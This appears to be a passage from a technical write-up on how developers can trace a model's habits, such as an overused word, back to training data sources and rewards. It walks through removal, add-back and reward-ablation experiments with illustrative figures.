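An investigator can avoid much of this problem by removing data by source instead of ranking individual examples. If the developer recorded which model wrote each response, the investigator can remove every response by one model, including those that show no obvious sign of the habit, without relying on a judge or probe to recognise it. For the control, the investigator should instead remove the same number of responses by other models. The investigator should also check that the retrained model still answers questions properly.

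If two sources can each sustain the habit, it will survive the removal of either one, so removing them one at a time will wrongly suggest that neither is responsible. Suppose half of the 4,000 examples in the earlier illustration came from QwQ-32B's text in mid-training and half from its answers in SFT, and that an example has the same effect in either stage. The investigator then needs four versions of the model: one trained with both sources, one with only the mid-training text, one with only the SFT answers, and one with neither.

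| | Keep the SFT answers | Remove the SFT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mid-training text | 99.97% | 98.2% |
| Remove the mid-training text | 98.2% | 0% |

Only the version without either source shows that they were responsible. It is also the most expensive, because the investigator has to repeat mid-training.

Adding data back is a more sensitive test than removing it. The investigator starts from a model without the habit and adds one suspected source at a time, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal. In the illustration, 1,000 examples that make no visible difference when removed produce 86% of the habit by themselves. This test can identify several sources that are each sufficient, but not which of them mattered most in the original training run, where all were present at once.

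The starting model must not have already been exposed to the habit, which may mean using the checkpoint from the end of pretraining if mid-training included chatbot answers. A second copy of that model should be trained on the same number of unrelated chat examples, in case training on any conversation would bring the habit out.

A developer who suspects a reward can repeat reinforcement learning without it. The habit may still fade slowly, because the recycled text contains answers written while the reward was active. In the first illustration, the word settled at 0.30% of responses. If the reward was the only reason for the amplification, removing it reduces the amplification factor a from 1.5 to 1. The next three models would use the word in 0.20%, 0.15% and 0.125% of responses, so someone who tested only the first of these models might conclude that the reward caused only part of the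 overuse.

The reward behind the habit may also have been used in training an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from stages such as reinforcement learning. If a verbal tic had reached a model the same way, changing the rewards in its latest run would not remove the source.

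Removing the reward in one run and deleting the word from the recycled text in another would show how much each contributes. In the illustration, the next model would use the word in 0.20% of responses if only the reward were removed, 0.075% if only the text were cleaned, and 0.05% with both changes. Cleaning the text would therefore account for most of the reduction.
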